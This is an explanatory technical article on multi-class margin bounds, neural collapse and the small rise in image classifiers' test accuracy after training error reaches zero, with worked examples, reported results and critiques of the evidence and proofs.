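# Multi-class margin bounds and the rise in test accuracy after training error reaches zero

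## Margins, class means and neural collapse

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed number of classes, such as cat, dog or ship. Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which engineers train by adjusting many numerical weights until the network labels a set of example pictures correctly. Training often continues long after the network stops making errors on these examples, and its accuracy on new pictures usually rises slightly during this time. Over the same period, the vectors it computes for the training pictures settle into a regular geometric pattern, which researchers call neural collapse.

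One proposed explanation for why test accuracy keeps rising after training error reaches zero is that margins keep growing, and larger margins come with stronger mathematical guarantees about unseen data. Margins are the amounts by which the score for the correct class exceeds the scores for the other classes.

### Scores and margins

In a network classifier, all the layers except the last turn an input $x$ into a feature vector $h(x)$. The last layer is linear and has one weight vector $w_c$ for each of the $C$ classes. The score for class $c$ is the inner product $s_c(x) = \langle w_c, h(x)\rangle$, sometimes with a constant added, and the network outputs the class with the highest score.

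Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss. This loss converts the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class $y$. A little algebra turns it into a function of the gaps between scores alone:

$$\ell(x,y) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{y' \neq y} e^{-(s_y(x) - s_{y'}(x))}\Big).$$

Each term in the sum shrinks as the correct score increases relative to the others, but never reaches zero. The loss therefore stays positive even when every predicted label is right, so training can keep reducing it.

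The same gaps define the margins. For two classes $y$ and $y'$, the pairwise margin $\gamma_{y,y'}$ is the smallest value of $s_y(x) - s_{y'}(x)$ over the training examples of class $y$. The smallest margin is the lowest pairwise margin over all pairs of classes. Take a toy problem with three classes and two training pictures in each:

| Picture | Score for cat | Score for dog | Score for ship |
|---|---|---|---|
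| Cat 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Cat 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Dog 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Ship 1 | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| Ship 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The correct class has the highest score in every row, so training error is zero. The cat score exceeds the dog score by 2 on the first cat picture and by 3 on the second, so the pairwise margin of cat over dog is the smaller gap, 2. The other five margins are 3 (cat over ship), 1 (dog over cat), 2 (dog over ship), 4 (ship over cat) and 5 (ship over dog). The smallest margin, 1, comes from a single picture, Dog 1. The margins of cat over dog and dog over cat differ, but Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges*, require one number to hold in both directions, so their definition allows at most 1 for cats and dogs.

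Raw margins are flawed because they depend on the scale of the weights. Multiplying the last-layer weights by 10 multiplies every score by 10. The smallest margin rises from 1 to 10, and the loss on Dog 1 drops from about 0.33 to about 0.00005, but the network labels every picture exactly as before. A normalised margin removes this effect by dividing the margin by a measure of the weights' size. If the last-layer weights initially have norm 4 (the square root of the sum of their squares), the normalised smallest margin is 1/4 before the change and 10/40 after it.

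In a deep network any layer can inflate the scores, so the divisor has to account for every layer. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, multiply together the layers' spectral norms, the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector. They then apply a correction factor and adjust for the size of the inputs. Their experiments suggest that the division matters in practice. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The raw margins looked similar, and only the normalised margins showed that the random labels were the harder problem.

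### Generalisation bounds and Rademacher complexity

Test error is the error rate on new examples from the same source as the training set. Nobody can compute it exactly from the training set, but a generalisation bound gives a ceiling for it: with a stated probability over the draw of the training set, test error is at most some computable quantity. The starting point for Bartlett and colleagues is a bound of a standard kind. For $n$ training examples, a chosen threshold $\gamma > 0$ and a class of candidate networks, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every network in the class satisfies

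$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \widehat{R}_\gamma \;+\; 2\,\mathfrak{R} \;+\; 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The term $\widehat{R}_\gamma$ is a stricter version of training error that counts a wrong label as a full error and a correct label with a margin below $\gamma$ as a partial one. It is zero once all margins reach $\gamma$. The last term allows for an unlucky draw of the training examples. With 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$, it is about 0.02, or two percentage points of error. The bound needs to hold for every network because training uses the data to select one, and a guarantee for a single network fixed in advance would not cover that choice.

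That leaves $\mathfrak{R}$, the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random signs. For a class $\mathcal{G}$ and inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the definition is

$$\mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal{G}) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \big(\sigma_1 g(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n g(x_n)\big)\Big],$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ by the toss of a fair coin, and the supremum (sup) is the best score that the functions $g$ in the class can reach. Toss a coin for each example, pick the function in the class that agrees best with the tosses, record the agreement, and average over many rounds of tossing. A class with a single function scores 0, because it has no way to adapt. A class that contains every possible assignment of signs scores 1. In between, a class with just the two constant functions $+1$ and $-1$ scores 0.375 on four examples and about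 0.008 on ten thousand. The idea behind the bound is that a good fit to the real labels is weak evidence of learning if the class could have fitted noise just as well.

The functions in the bound above are the strict training losses, not the raw scores. A larger $\gamma$ makes these losses less sensitive to small changes in score, so a large margin can lower the complexity term.

This theory is hard to apply to neural networks. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones and trained an Inception network, a standard image classifier, on them. It reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing among ten classes would give. They concluded that the Rademacher complexity of such a class is close to 1. The resulting bound is vacuous because it only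 limits the error rate to 1 or some larger number, and no error rate can exceed 1. A useful margin bound therefore has to use the complexity of a narrower class than all the functions the architecture can compute, such as the networks whose weights stay below a certain size. Even then, the supremum in the definition makes exact evaluation intractable in practice, as *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out, so theorists work with upper bounds on the complexity.

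*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) describes normalising for the size of the weights as critical to a valid margin bound. Without it, scaling up the weights of a network with no training errors would make the margin term of the bound arbitrarily small without changing the network's errors on new data.

### The terminal phase and neural collapse

The modern study of late training starts with Papyan, Han and Donoho's *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). They trained standard VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven image datasets for 300 or 350 passes through the data. They define the terminal phase of training as the period after training error first reaches zero, during which the training loss keeps falling towards zero. In their measurements, they placed the start of this phase at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6%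 for ImageNet, because some of the datasets contain wrong labels that can prevent a perfect fit.

Their description of what happens next uses averages. The class mean $\mu_c$ is the average feature of the training examples in class $c$, and the global mean $\mu_G$ is the average over all classes. In the datasets they used, every class has the same number of examples. They found four tendencies:

- NC1, variability collapse. The features of each class gather at their class mean, so the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ tends to zero.
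- NC2, convergence to a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF. The centred class means $\mu_c - \mu_G$ approach equal lengths, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches $-1/(C-1)$.
- NC3, self-duality. The last-layer weight vectors line up with the centred class means, and the two sets become equal up to a common scale.
- NC4, nearest class centre. The network comes to choose the class whose mean lies closest to the feature, $\arg\min_c \|h - \mu_c\|$.

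Papyan and colleagues measured NC1 with $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^\dagger)/C$, which compares the scatter $\Sigma_W$ within classes with the scatter $\Sigma_B$ of the class means around the global mean ($\dagger$ marks a pseudoinverse). Merely shrinking the features towards the origin would not lower this number. They also proved that NC3 and NC4 follow from NC1 and NC2 if the last layer is the linear classifier with the widest margin for its weight size.

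The simplex ETF has an explicit formula. In its standard position its $C$ vectors are the columns of

$$M^\star = \sqrt{\frac{C}{C-1}}\Big(I - \frac{1}{C}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\Big),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ the vector of ones. Any rotation or rescaling of these vectors counts as a simplex ETF too. For three classes the columns are roughly $(0.82, -0.41, -0.41)$ and its two rearrangements. Each has length 1, and the inner product of any two is $-1/2$, an angle of 120 degrees. The three add up to zero and so lie in a plane, where they look like the spokes from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners. Four classes give a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes the angle is down to about 96 degrees.

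If $C$ unit vectors are separated by equal angles, their pairwise cosine $a$ is at least $-1/(C-1)$. This is because the squared length of their sum is $C + C(C-1)a$, which cannot be negative.

With three classes, the features end up in three tight clusters at the corners of the triangle, and each class's weight vector points at its cluster. If features and weight vectors all have length $\rho$, an example's score is $\rho^2$ for its own class and $-\rho^2/2$ for each of the others, so all six pairwise margins equal $1.5\rho^2$. This is a special case of a lemma in *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023). For any number of classes, the pairwise margin under full collapse is $\rho^2$ minus the inner product of the two classes' weight vectors.

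Reaching the terminal phase does not guarantee collapse. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, compared training algorithms over about 3,900 runs. They found collapse with stochastic gradient descent and with Adam, which adapts its step size to each weight, but not with AdamW, a variant of Adam that applies weight decay (a steady shrinkage of the weights) in a separate step instead of through the gradient. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, the NC1 measure ended at 0.04 under Adam and 0.20 under AdamW, although both brought training error almost to zero.

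### The unconstrained features model

Most proofs about neural collapse use a simplified model of training called the unconstrained features model. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) proposed it under that name in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*. The model drops every layer before the last and treats each training example's feature vector as a free variable, optimised together with the last-layer weights. Researchers usually justify this by arguing that large networks can place the features of their training examples almost anywhere. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, showed that with cross-entropy and weight decay the model's only global minima are simplex ETFs, and that it has no other local minima where training could get stuck. Later work includes the earlier layers. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025),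 in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, proved that the global optima of these two architectures, under regularisation, are approximately collapsed, and that the approximation gets closer as depth grows.

With this simplification, each free variable belongs to one training example, and the model has no rule for producing a feature for a new picture. Mixon and colleagues wrote that such features have "no hope of generalizing to a test set". The model can explain why the training features collapse, but any claim about unseen pictures needs a further argument.

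### Three answers to one question

In the measurements of Papyan and colleagues, test error fell by a median of about 0.35 percentage points during the terminal phase, after training error had reached zero. Researchers disagree about the cause. In *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges*, Gao and colleagues argue that the margins keep growing, which tightens a generalisation bound based on them. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) argue in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that collapse is mainly an optimisation phenomenon with no clear connection to generalisation, since a network can collapse perfectly on its training examples and still do no better than chance on new ones. Others propose causes other than the training margin, such as the way features of unseen examples cluster. Han, Adilova and colleagues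 (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, point to the flatness of the loss, meaning how little it changes under small changes to the weights.

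## How much test accuracy improves after training error reaches zero

The main evidence for late improvement is a table by Papyan and colleagues, who recorded the test accuracy of 21 networks at the first epoch (pass through the training data) with zero training error and again at the last epoch. Accuracy rose in 18 networks and fell in three. The mean gain was 0.50 percentage points, and the median was 0.35.

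### The 21 networks

The 21 results come from training each of the three architectures on each of seven datasets: FashionMNIST, handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), three sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10) and the much larger ImageNet. VGG is a plain stack of layers, while ResNet and DenseNet add connections that skip over layers. Papyan and colleagues did not use data augmentation, the common practice of training on flipped, cropped or otherwise altered copies of the pictures. Leaving it out makes the training set easier to fit perfectly but usually lowers test accuracy somewhat. Ten of the 21 results are below.

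| Dataset | Network | Test accuracy at zero training error (%) | Test accuracy at last epoch (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ResNet | 99.32 | 99.71 | +0.39 |
| SVHN | ResNet | 94.64 | 95.70 | +1.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 87.85 | 88.65 | +0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 88.72 | 89.44 | +0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 91.14 | 91.19 | +0.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 77.19 | 76.56 | −0.63 |
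| STL-10 | DenseNet | 67.79 | 70.81 | +3.02 |
| ImageNet | VGG | 47.26 | 50.12 | +2.86 |
| ImageNet | ResNet | 65.41 | 64.45 | −0.96 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet | 65.04 | 62.38 | −2.66 |

The gains are very uneven. Three networks gained nearly three points each (VGG and DenseNet on STL-10, and VGG on ImageNet), and without them the mean gain drops to about 0.10 points. VGG improved on every dataset, by 1.23 points on average, compared with 0.26 for ResNet and 0.01 for DenseNet. DenseNet, which gained the least on average, was the most accurate of the three at zero training error on five of the seven datasets. Some of the gains are also tiny. DenseNet's rise of 0.05 points on CIFAR-10 amounts to five more correctly classified images out of 10,000.

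Papyan and colleagues also measured robustness, meaning how much someone has to alter a picture before the network changes its answer. For 100 test pictures per network, they used the search method DeepFool to look for the smallest such alteration, and divided its size by the size of the picture. Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, this ratio rose by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452. The mean is almost ten times the median, so a few networks must have improved far more than the rest. Most of the improvement in robustness during training came in the terminal phase. This fits with growing margins, although the margins in the bounds are gaps between scores rather than distances between pictures.

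### Learning-rate cuts, selection and noise

If rises and falls were equally likely and the 21 results were independent, 18 or more rises would happen about once in 1,300 tries, so random noise alone is an unlikely explanation. But a bias that pushed most of the comparisons in the same direction could produce this pattern, and the design allows at least two such biases.

Some of the gain may come from cuts to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Papyan and colleagues cut it tenfold twice, after one third and two thirds of training (one half and three quarters for ImageNet). Test accuracy often jumps at such a cut. *How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (2019) describes a boost in accuracy when the rate drops, mainly on the more complex patterns in the data. According to *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization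 Analyses* (2020), researchers usually stop training soon after the final cut because accuracy is best then. If a network reached zero training error before a cut, the jump would count towards its gain in the terminal phase, even though the cut caused it. The table has no readings from just before and just after the cuts, so readers cannot subtract the jump. A network that reached zero error only after the last cut would not have this problem.

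*Understanding the Generalization Benefits of Late Learning Rate Decay* (2024) describes an experiment in which a VGG network was trained on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.1, and separate runs were started from different points in that training with the rate cut to 0.01. Once the training loss had settled, after about 500 epochs, the timing of the cut hardly affected the training loss, but later cuts gave a lower test loss.

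The other possible bias comes from how Papyan and colleagues selected the networks. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they tried 25 learning rates (10 for ImageNet) and kept the run with the lowest test error in the last epoch. This favours runs whose final accuracy was high by chance. Suppose all 25 rates were equally good, and chance moved each accuracy reading by about 0.2 points (one standard deviation), independently at the two epochs. The best of the 25 final readings would then be about 0.39 points too high on average, while the earlier reading from the same run would not be inflated. The table would show a gain of 0.39 points where there was none, slightly more than the median gain that Papyan and colleagues found. The true inflation is probably smaller, because the rates ranged from 0.0001 to 0.25, so many of them probably had little chance of being selected, and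 a run with high accuracy by chance at one epoch tends to have it at the other too.

The selection also puts early stopping at a disadvantage, because someone who planned to stop at zero training error would choose the learning rate that worked best at that point, which could be different. A fairer test would compare the best run for stopping early with the best run for training to the end, choosing both with separate pictures.

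Finally, the table has no error bars. Retraining a network from a different random start usually changes its accuracy a little, and one selected run per row is not enough to estimate this variation. The gains of two or three points are probably too large to be noise, but the many gains of a few tenths of a point could easily be noise.

### Improvement during collapse

Calling these gains an improvement "after neural collapse" would be misleading. Papyan and colleagues started the comparison at zero training error, when collapse was still far from complete, and they describe accuracy as improving while collapse progresses. Hui and colleagues define collapse as a limit that the features approach as training time goes to infinity, so no finite run gets past it. Zhao and colleagues point out that, in practice, the measures of collapse level off at small values above zero, and researchers have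 no rigorous criterion for deciding when collapse has happened.

Some networks stay well short of neural collapse. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) trained a network with cross-entropy for 600 epochs. Training accuracy was 100% from epoch 10, but the within-class spread never fell below 0.076, and Rupa's usual threshold for collapse is 0.01. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports no strong evidence of collapse in a ResNet-50 and a language model on four standard benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. Hui and colleagues took the same kind of measurements as Papyan and colleagues and found that the spread did not become negligible for VGG on CIFAR-10 or STL-10. In the original table, VGG gained 0.80 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.85 on STL-10. Both gains were above the median, even though collapse may well have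 been incomplete.

In the three-class example of full collapse, every pairwise margin was $1.5\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the length of the features and weight vectors. Further training can still increase $\rho$, but the margin divided by the lengths of the feature and the weight vector stays at 1.5. So if growth in this normalized margin explains the improvement in test accuracy, that improvement must happen before the network fully collapses.

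Accuracy and collapse can also improve together without one depending on the other. Zhao and colleagues moved in steps from the AdamW training algorithm to Adam while keeping the total weight decay fixed. Collapse became steadily stronger, but validation accuracy (accuracy on images held out from training) barely changed. They used MNIST, where accuracy is usually so close to 100% that a real benefit would be hard to see.

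### A long run at a constant learning rate

In an earlier experiment, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs at a constant learning rate, which avoids the problem of learning-rate cuts. They used the experiment to illustrate a theorem about margins in linear classifiers in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*.

| Epoch | Norm of last-layer weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
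|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

By epoch 400, the network was in the terminal phase, with training accuracy above 99.9%. Over the next 3,600 epochs, its validation error fell by 0.2 points, while its validation loss rose by about half.

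The loss can rise while the error falls because the weights keep growing, which makes every wrong answer more confident. For example, if a network sorts ten pictures into two classes, nine correctly with a margin of 3 and one wrongly with a margin of −1, the average cross-entropy loss is about 0.18. Doubling the last-layer weights doubles all the margins without changing any label. The loss on the nine correct pictures falls nearly to zero, but the loss on the wrong one rises from 1.31 to 2.13, and the average rises to about 0.21. Someone who stopped training when the validation loss began to rise would miss any later gain in accuracy, so Soudry and colleagues recommend watching the error instead.

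The late gain is also small compared with the noise in this run. Validation error rose by 0.7 points between epochs 100 and 200 before falling again. A figure caption in the same paper gives the final error as 8.3%, but the table gives 8.9%, a difference three times as large as the late gain.

Reducing the training loss to zero may not be the best policy. *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* (2020) tested flooding, a method that keeps the training loss from falling below a chosen level. The level with the best validation accuracy often still allowed zero training error, which suggests that a network can benefit from fitting every label even when reducing the loss further doesn't help.

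### Recent training recipes and noisy labels

The original comparison is harder to repeat with modern training recipes because many networks trained with them never reach zero training error. *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) notes that strong augmentation often prevents perfect training accuracy, and that the settings that do allow it may not give the best validation performance. In *Hypernym Bias* (2025), just adding mirror images to the training data kept a ResNet-152 from reaching 100% accuracy, and neural collapse did not appear.

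Longer training still helps under such recipes. *Ctrl-A* (2026), which studies ways to adjust augmentation during training, reports CIFAR-10 accuracy that kept rising with training length, up to 97.87% at 500 epochs (an average of five runs). But strong augmentation keeps supplying new variants of the pictures, so this gain may come from learning more about the images and need not involve a terminal phase. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) is closer to the original question, because training accuracy had levelled off above 99% by about epoch 100. Its network scored 92.89% on CIFAR-10 after 100 epochs and 94.22% after 200. This gain is larger than most in the 2020 table, but a training accuracy above 99% can still leave hundreds of errors among 50,000 pictures.

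Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, ran a more demanding test with about 30 random starts per network and a constant learning rate. Their training set contained 5,600 correctly labelled cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, plus 1,400 cars that they labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. The cars can't help a network tell cats from dogs. In small or shallow networks, accuracy on new cats and dogs fell once the network started memorising the cars. The larger, deeper networks were most accurate after they had fitted every random label, and they lost little accuracy afterwards. The main experiments used squared error as the loss, but they report the same pattern with cross-entropy, augmentation and a decaying learning rate.

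Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also mathematically analysed a simpler learner that compares inputs using a fixed similarity function. The function has a linear part that picks up the general rule and a higher-order part that can memorise exceptions. If the linear part is strong enough relative to the higher-order part, test error reaches a minimum and then rises. Otherwise, test error keeps falling until the learner has fitted every label. Late training can therefore help or hurt depending on the learner, even when the data are the same. They leave open how a deep network would come to have the favourable balance.

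### Grokking

The most extreme late improvements come from a different kind of task. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. The network was trained on half of all possible division problems and tested on the rest. It answered nearly all the training problems correctly within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of solving the test problems until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to get nearly all of them right. Power and colleagues called this delayed jump grokking. They did not lower the learning rate during training, so a rate cut cannot have caused the jump.

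Grokking shows that almost all of the improvement in test accuracy can come after training error reaches zero. It is less clear how much grokking has in common with the gains of a fraction of a percentage point seen in image classifiers. Power and colleagues saw the long delay when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise within the time allowed. With more data, the training and validation curves stayed closer together. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) also contrasts grokking with typical large-scale training, where test performance closely follows training performance. However, grokking is not confined to arithmetic, as Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, text and molecules in *Omnigrok*.

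Very long training can also undo the improvement. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a small network on part of MNIST for about ten million steps without weight decay. Its test accuracy peaked at around one million steps and then dropped to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. Adding weight decay made the drop smaller. Papyan and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with weight decay, but only for roughly 137,000 steps, so their table doesn't show whether the gains would have lasted with longer training.

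## The case that growing margins explain the improvement

Gao and colleagues argue that test accuracy keeps rising in the terminal phase because margins keep growing. They introduced the argument in *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* in April 2023 and developed it in *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* that October. It combines a result linking falling training loss to growth in the smallest margin with an upper bound on test error that decreases as margins grow.

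### How a falling loss forces the smallest margin up

Write $p$ for the smallest margin and $L$ for the cross-entropy loss added up over all $N$ training examples. According to Theorem 4.1 of the October paper, if $L$ tends to zero during training, then $p$ grows without limit. The proof squeezes the loss between two functions of the smallest margin:

$$\log\big(1+e^{-p}\big) \;\le\; L \;\le\; N\log\big(1+(C-1)e^{-p}\big).$$

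Both sides of the inequality follow from the loss on a single example, which is the logarithm of 1 plus a sum of terms $e^{-\text{gap}}$, one for each rival class. The smallest gap across all examples and rivals is $p$. An example with that gap contributes at least $\log(1+e^{-p})$ to the total loss, and the other examples can only add to this, which gives the left side. For the right side, each of the $C-1$ terms is at most $e^{-p}$, so each of the $N$ examples contributes at most $\log(1+(C-1)e^{-p})$, and the total loss is at most $N\log(1+(C-1)e^{-p})$.

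In the toy problem with three classes and six pictures, the smallest margin is 1. The bounds for that margin put the total loss between 0.31 and 3.31, and the actual total is 0.73.

The left inequality is enough to prove the theorem. If $L$ goes to zero, $\log(1+e^{-p})$ must also go to zero, which happens only when $p$ goes to infinity. Gao and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a longer proof that uses inverse functions and the mean value theorem. The right inequality gives the converse, that the loss tends to zero if the smallest margin grows without limit.

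Solving the two inequalities for $p$ also shows how fast the smallest margin grows. Once the loss is small, $p$ lies between roughly $\log(1/L)$ and $\log(1/L) + \log(N(C-1))$. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and ten classes, this range has a width of about 13. In the long run, the smallest margin grows by about 2.3 each time the loss falls tenfold.

Gao and colleagues state the theorem for the unconstrained features model under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. But its inequalities involve only the scores, so they hold for any network and any training method, provided the loss tends to zero.

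Their own experiments used weight decay, so they do not meet that last condition. A network can bring the cross-entropy loss to zero only by letting its scores grow without limit, and weight decay normally stops that growth. In the April paper, Gao and colleagues report ten VGG networks that reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an average training loss of 0.0018 or 0.0019. By the right-hand inequality, a network with an average loss of 0.0019 has a smallest margin of at most about 8.5.

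The left inequality is almost useless at this loss. An average loss of 0.0019 over 50,000 pictures is a total of 95, and the inequality guarantees that every label is correct only when the total is below $\log 2$, or about 0.69. So the theorem describes the limit of an endless run without weight decay. Finding the margins in a real run of a few hundred epochs requires measuring them.

### The link to support vector machines

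A support vector machine is a linear classifier that separates the classes by the widest margin possible for the size of its weights. The training examples closest to the boundary, called support vectors, determine where the boundary goes. Gao and colleagues describe the last layer of a network in the terminal phase as a potential multi-class support vector machine, because reducing the loss and widening the smallest margin become the same task as the loss approaches zero. They write that task as

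$$\max_{w,\,h}\; \gamma \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle w_y - w_{y'},\, h\rangle \ge \gamma$$

for every training feature $h$, its class $y$ and every rival $y'$.

This problem has no solution as written, because scaling up the weights raises $\gamma$ without limit. A support vector machine needs a constraint on size. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, give a version for the unconstrained features model that has one:

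$$\min_{W,H}\; \tfrac12\|W\|_F^2 + \tfrac12\|H\|_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle w_y - w_{y'},\, h\rangle \ge 1,$$

where $W$ collects the weight vectors, $H$ collects the features, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. Requiring a margin of 1 and shrinking the vectors leads to the same arrangement as limiting the size of the vectors and widening the margin.

Garrod and colleagues credit Ji and colleagues (2022) with showing that the best solutions to this problem are collapsed ones, and that gradient flow on cross-entropy converges in direction to a point that satisfies the standard first-order conditions for an optimum. Such a point could still be a saddle, which is a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others. Whether training reaches the widest margin therefore remained open, even in this simplified model.

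Garrod and colleagues proved that training leads to collapse for one special family of starting weights, when the number of classes is a power of two, all classes have the same number of examples, and there is no weight decay. Even then, the path can be indirect. For eight or more classes, they constructed starting points from which the network at first moves away from collapse by natural measures of distance. Training also slows down exponentially as the scores grow, so a run with an unlucky start can stay near a saddle for arbitrarily long. They add that training avoids these saddles when it starts from the usual small random weights, which would explain why people rarely see such detours in practice.

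The April paper makes a stronger claim than the October one, but that claim is false as stated. According to its Lemma C.6, any sequence of weights and features whose loss tends to zero converges to the arrangement that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. But suppose a network already labels every training picture correctly, and someone multiplies its last-layer weights by 10, then by 100, and so on. The loss tends to zero, yet the arrangement never changes. The October theorem keeps only the conclusion that the smallest margin grows, which is correct.

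### The two-class bound

The second part of the argument builds on a bound for two classes by Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari (2008), in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, who adapted it from an earlier theorem of Koltchinskii and Panchenko. Take a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions $f$ whose sign decides between two labels and whose values never exceed $K$ in absolute value. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ training examples, every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ and every threshold $\gamma > 0$ satisfy

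$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \widehat{E}_\gamma \;+\; \frac{4\,\mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal{F})}{\gamma} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{\log(\log_2(4K/\gamma))}{n}} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\widehat{E}_\gamma$ is the fraction of training examples with a margin below $\gamma$, and $\mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal{F})$ is the Rademacher complexity of the functions $f$ themselves.

The proof replaces the error count with a ramp loss, which falls linearly from 1 at a margin of zero to 0 at a margin of $\gamma$. The ramp has slope $1/\gamma$, so a change in margin changes the loss by at most $1/\gamma$ times as much. The complexity of the losses is therefore at most $\mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal{F})/\gamma$. A classifier with margins twice as wide can use a ramp half as steep, which halves the capacity term.

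At this stage the bound only holds for a threshold chosen before seeing the data, but the margins are known only after training. Kakade and colleagues therefore prove the bound for a grid of thresholds, $K$, $K/2$, $K/4$ and so on, with a smaller allowance for failure at each step. Rounding any other threshold down to the nearest grid point shrinks it by at most a factor of 2, which turns the usual factor of 2 in front of the complexity into 4.

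The log-log term appears because the bound must hold over the whole grid. When $K/\gamma$ rises from a thousand to a million, $\log(\log_2(4K/\gamma))$ rises only from about 2.5 to 3.1, so almost all of the benefit of a larger margin comes through the capacity term.

Kakade and colleagues also bound the complexity of linear classifiers on fixed features. If the feature vectors have length at most $X$ and the weight vector has length at most $W$, then $\mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal{F}) \le XW/\sqrt{n}$. The capacity term is then at most $4XW/(\gamma\sqrt{n})$, so doubling the margin reduces this bound as much as quadrupling the number of training examples. A deep network also learns its features, so its class of functions is much richer and this formula no longer applies.

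### From two classes to many

Gao and colleagues extend the two-class result to any number of classes in their Multiclass Margin Bound (Theorem 3.8 of the April paper and Theorem 4.4 of the October one). Let $\pi_y$ be the share of class $y$ among all pictures and $N_y$ the number of training examples in class $y$. The test error is the average of the classes' error rates, weighted by $\pi_y$.

Within class $y$, the network makes a mistake when at least one rival class outscores $y$. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. This gives

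$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \sum_{y} \pi_y \sum_{y' \neq y} \Pr\big(s_y(x) - s_{y'}(x) \le 0 \,\big|\, \text{class } y\big).$$

Each probability on the right belongs to a two-class problem, in which the function $s_y - s_{y'}$ should be positive on pictures of class $y$. The two-class bound therefore applies to each ordered pair of classes separately, with $N_y$ examples and a threshold $\gamma_{y,y'}$ of its own. There are $C(C-1)$ ordered pairs, and all of the bounds have to hold at once, so each pair gets a failure probability of $\delta/(C(C-1))$. Adding everything up gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

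$$\text{test error} \le \sum_{y} \pi_y \sum_{y' \neq y} \left[ \frac{4\,\mathfrak{R}_{N_y}(\mathcal{F})}{\gamma_{y,y'}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(\log_2(4K/\gamma_{y,y'}))}{N_y}} + \widehat{E}_{y,y'} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(C(C-1)/\delta)}{2N_y}} \right].$$

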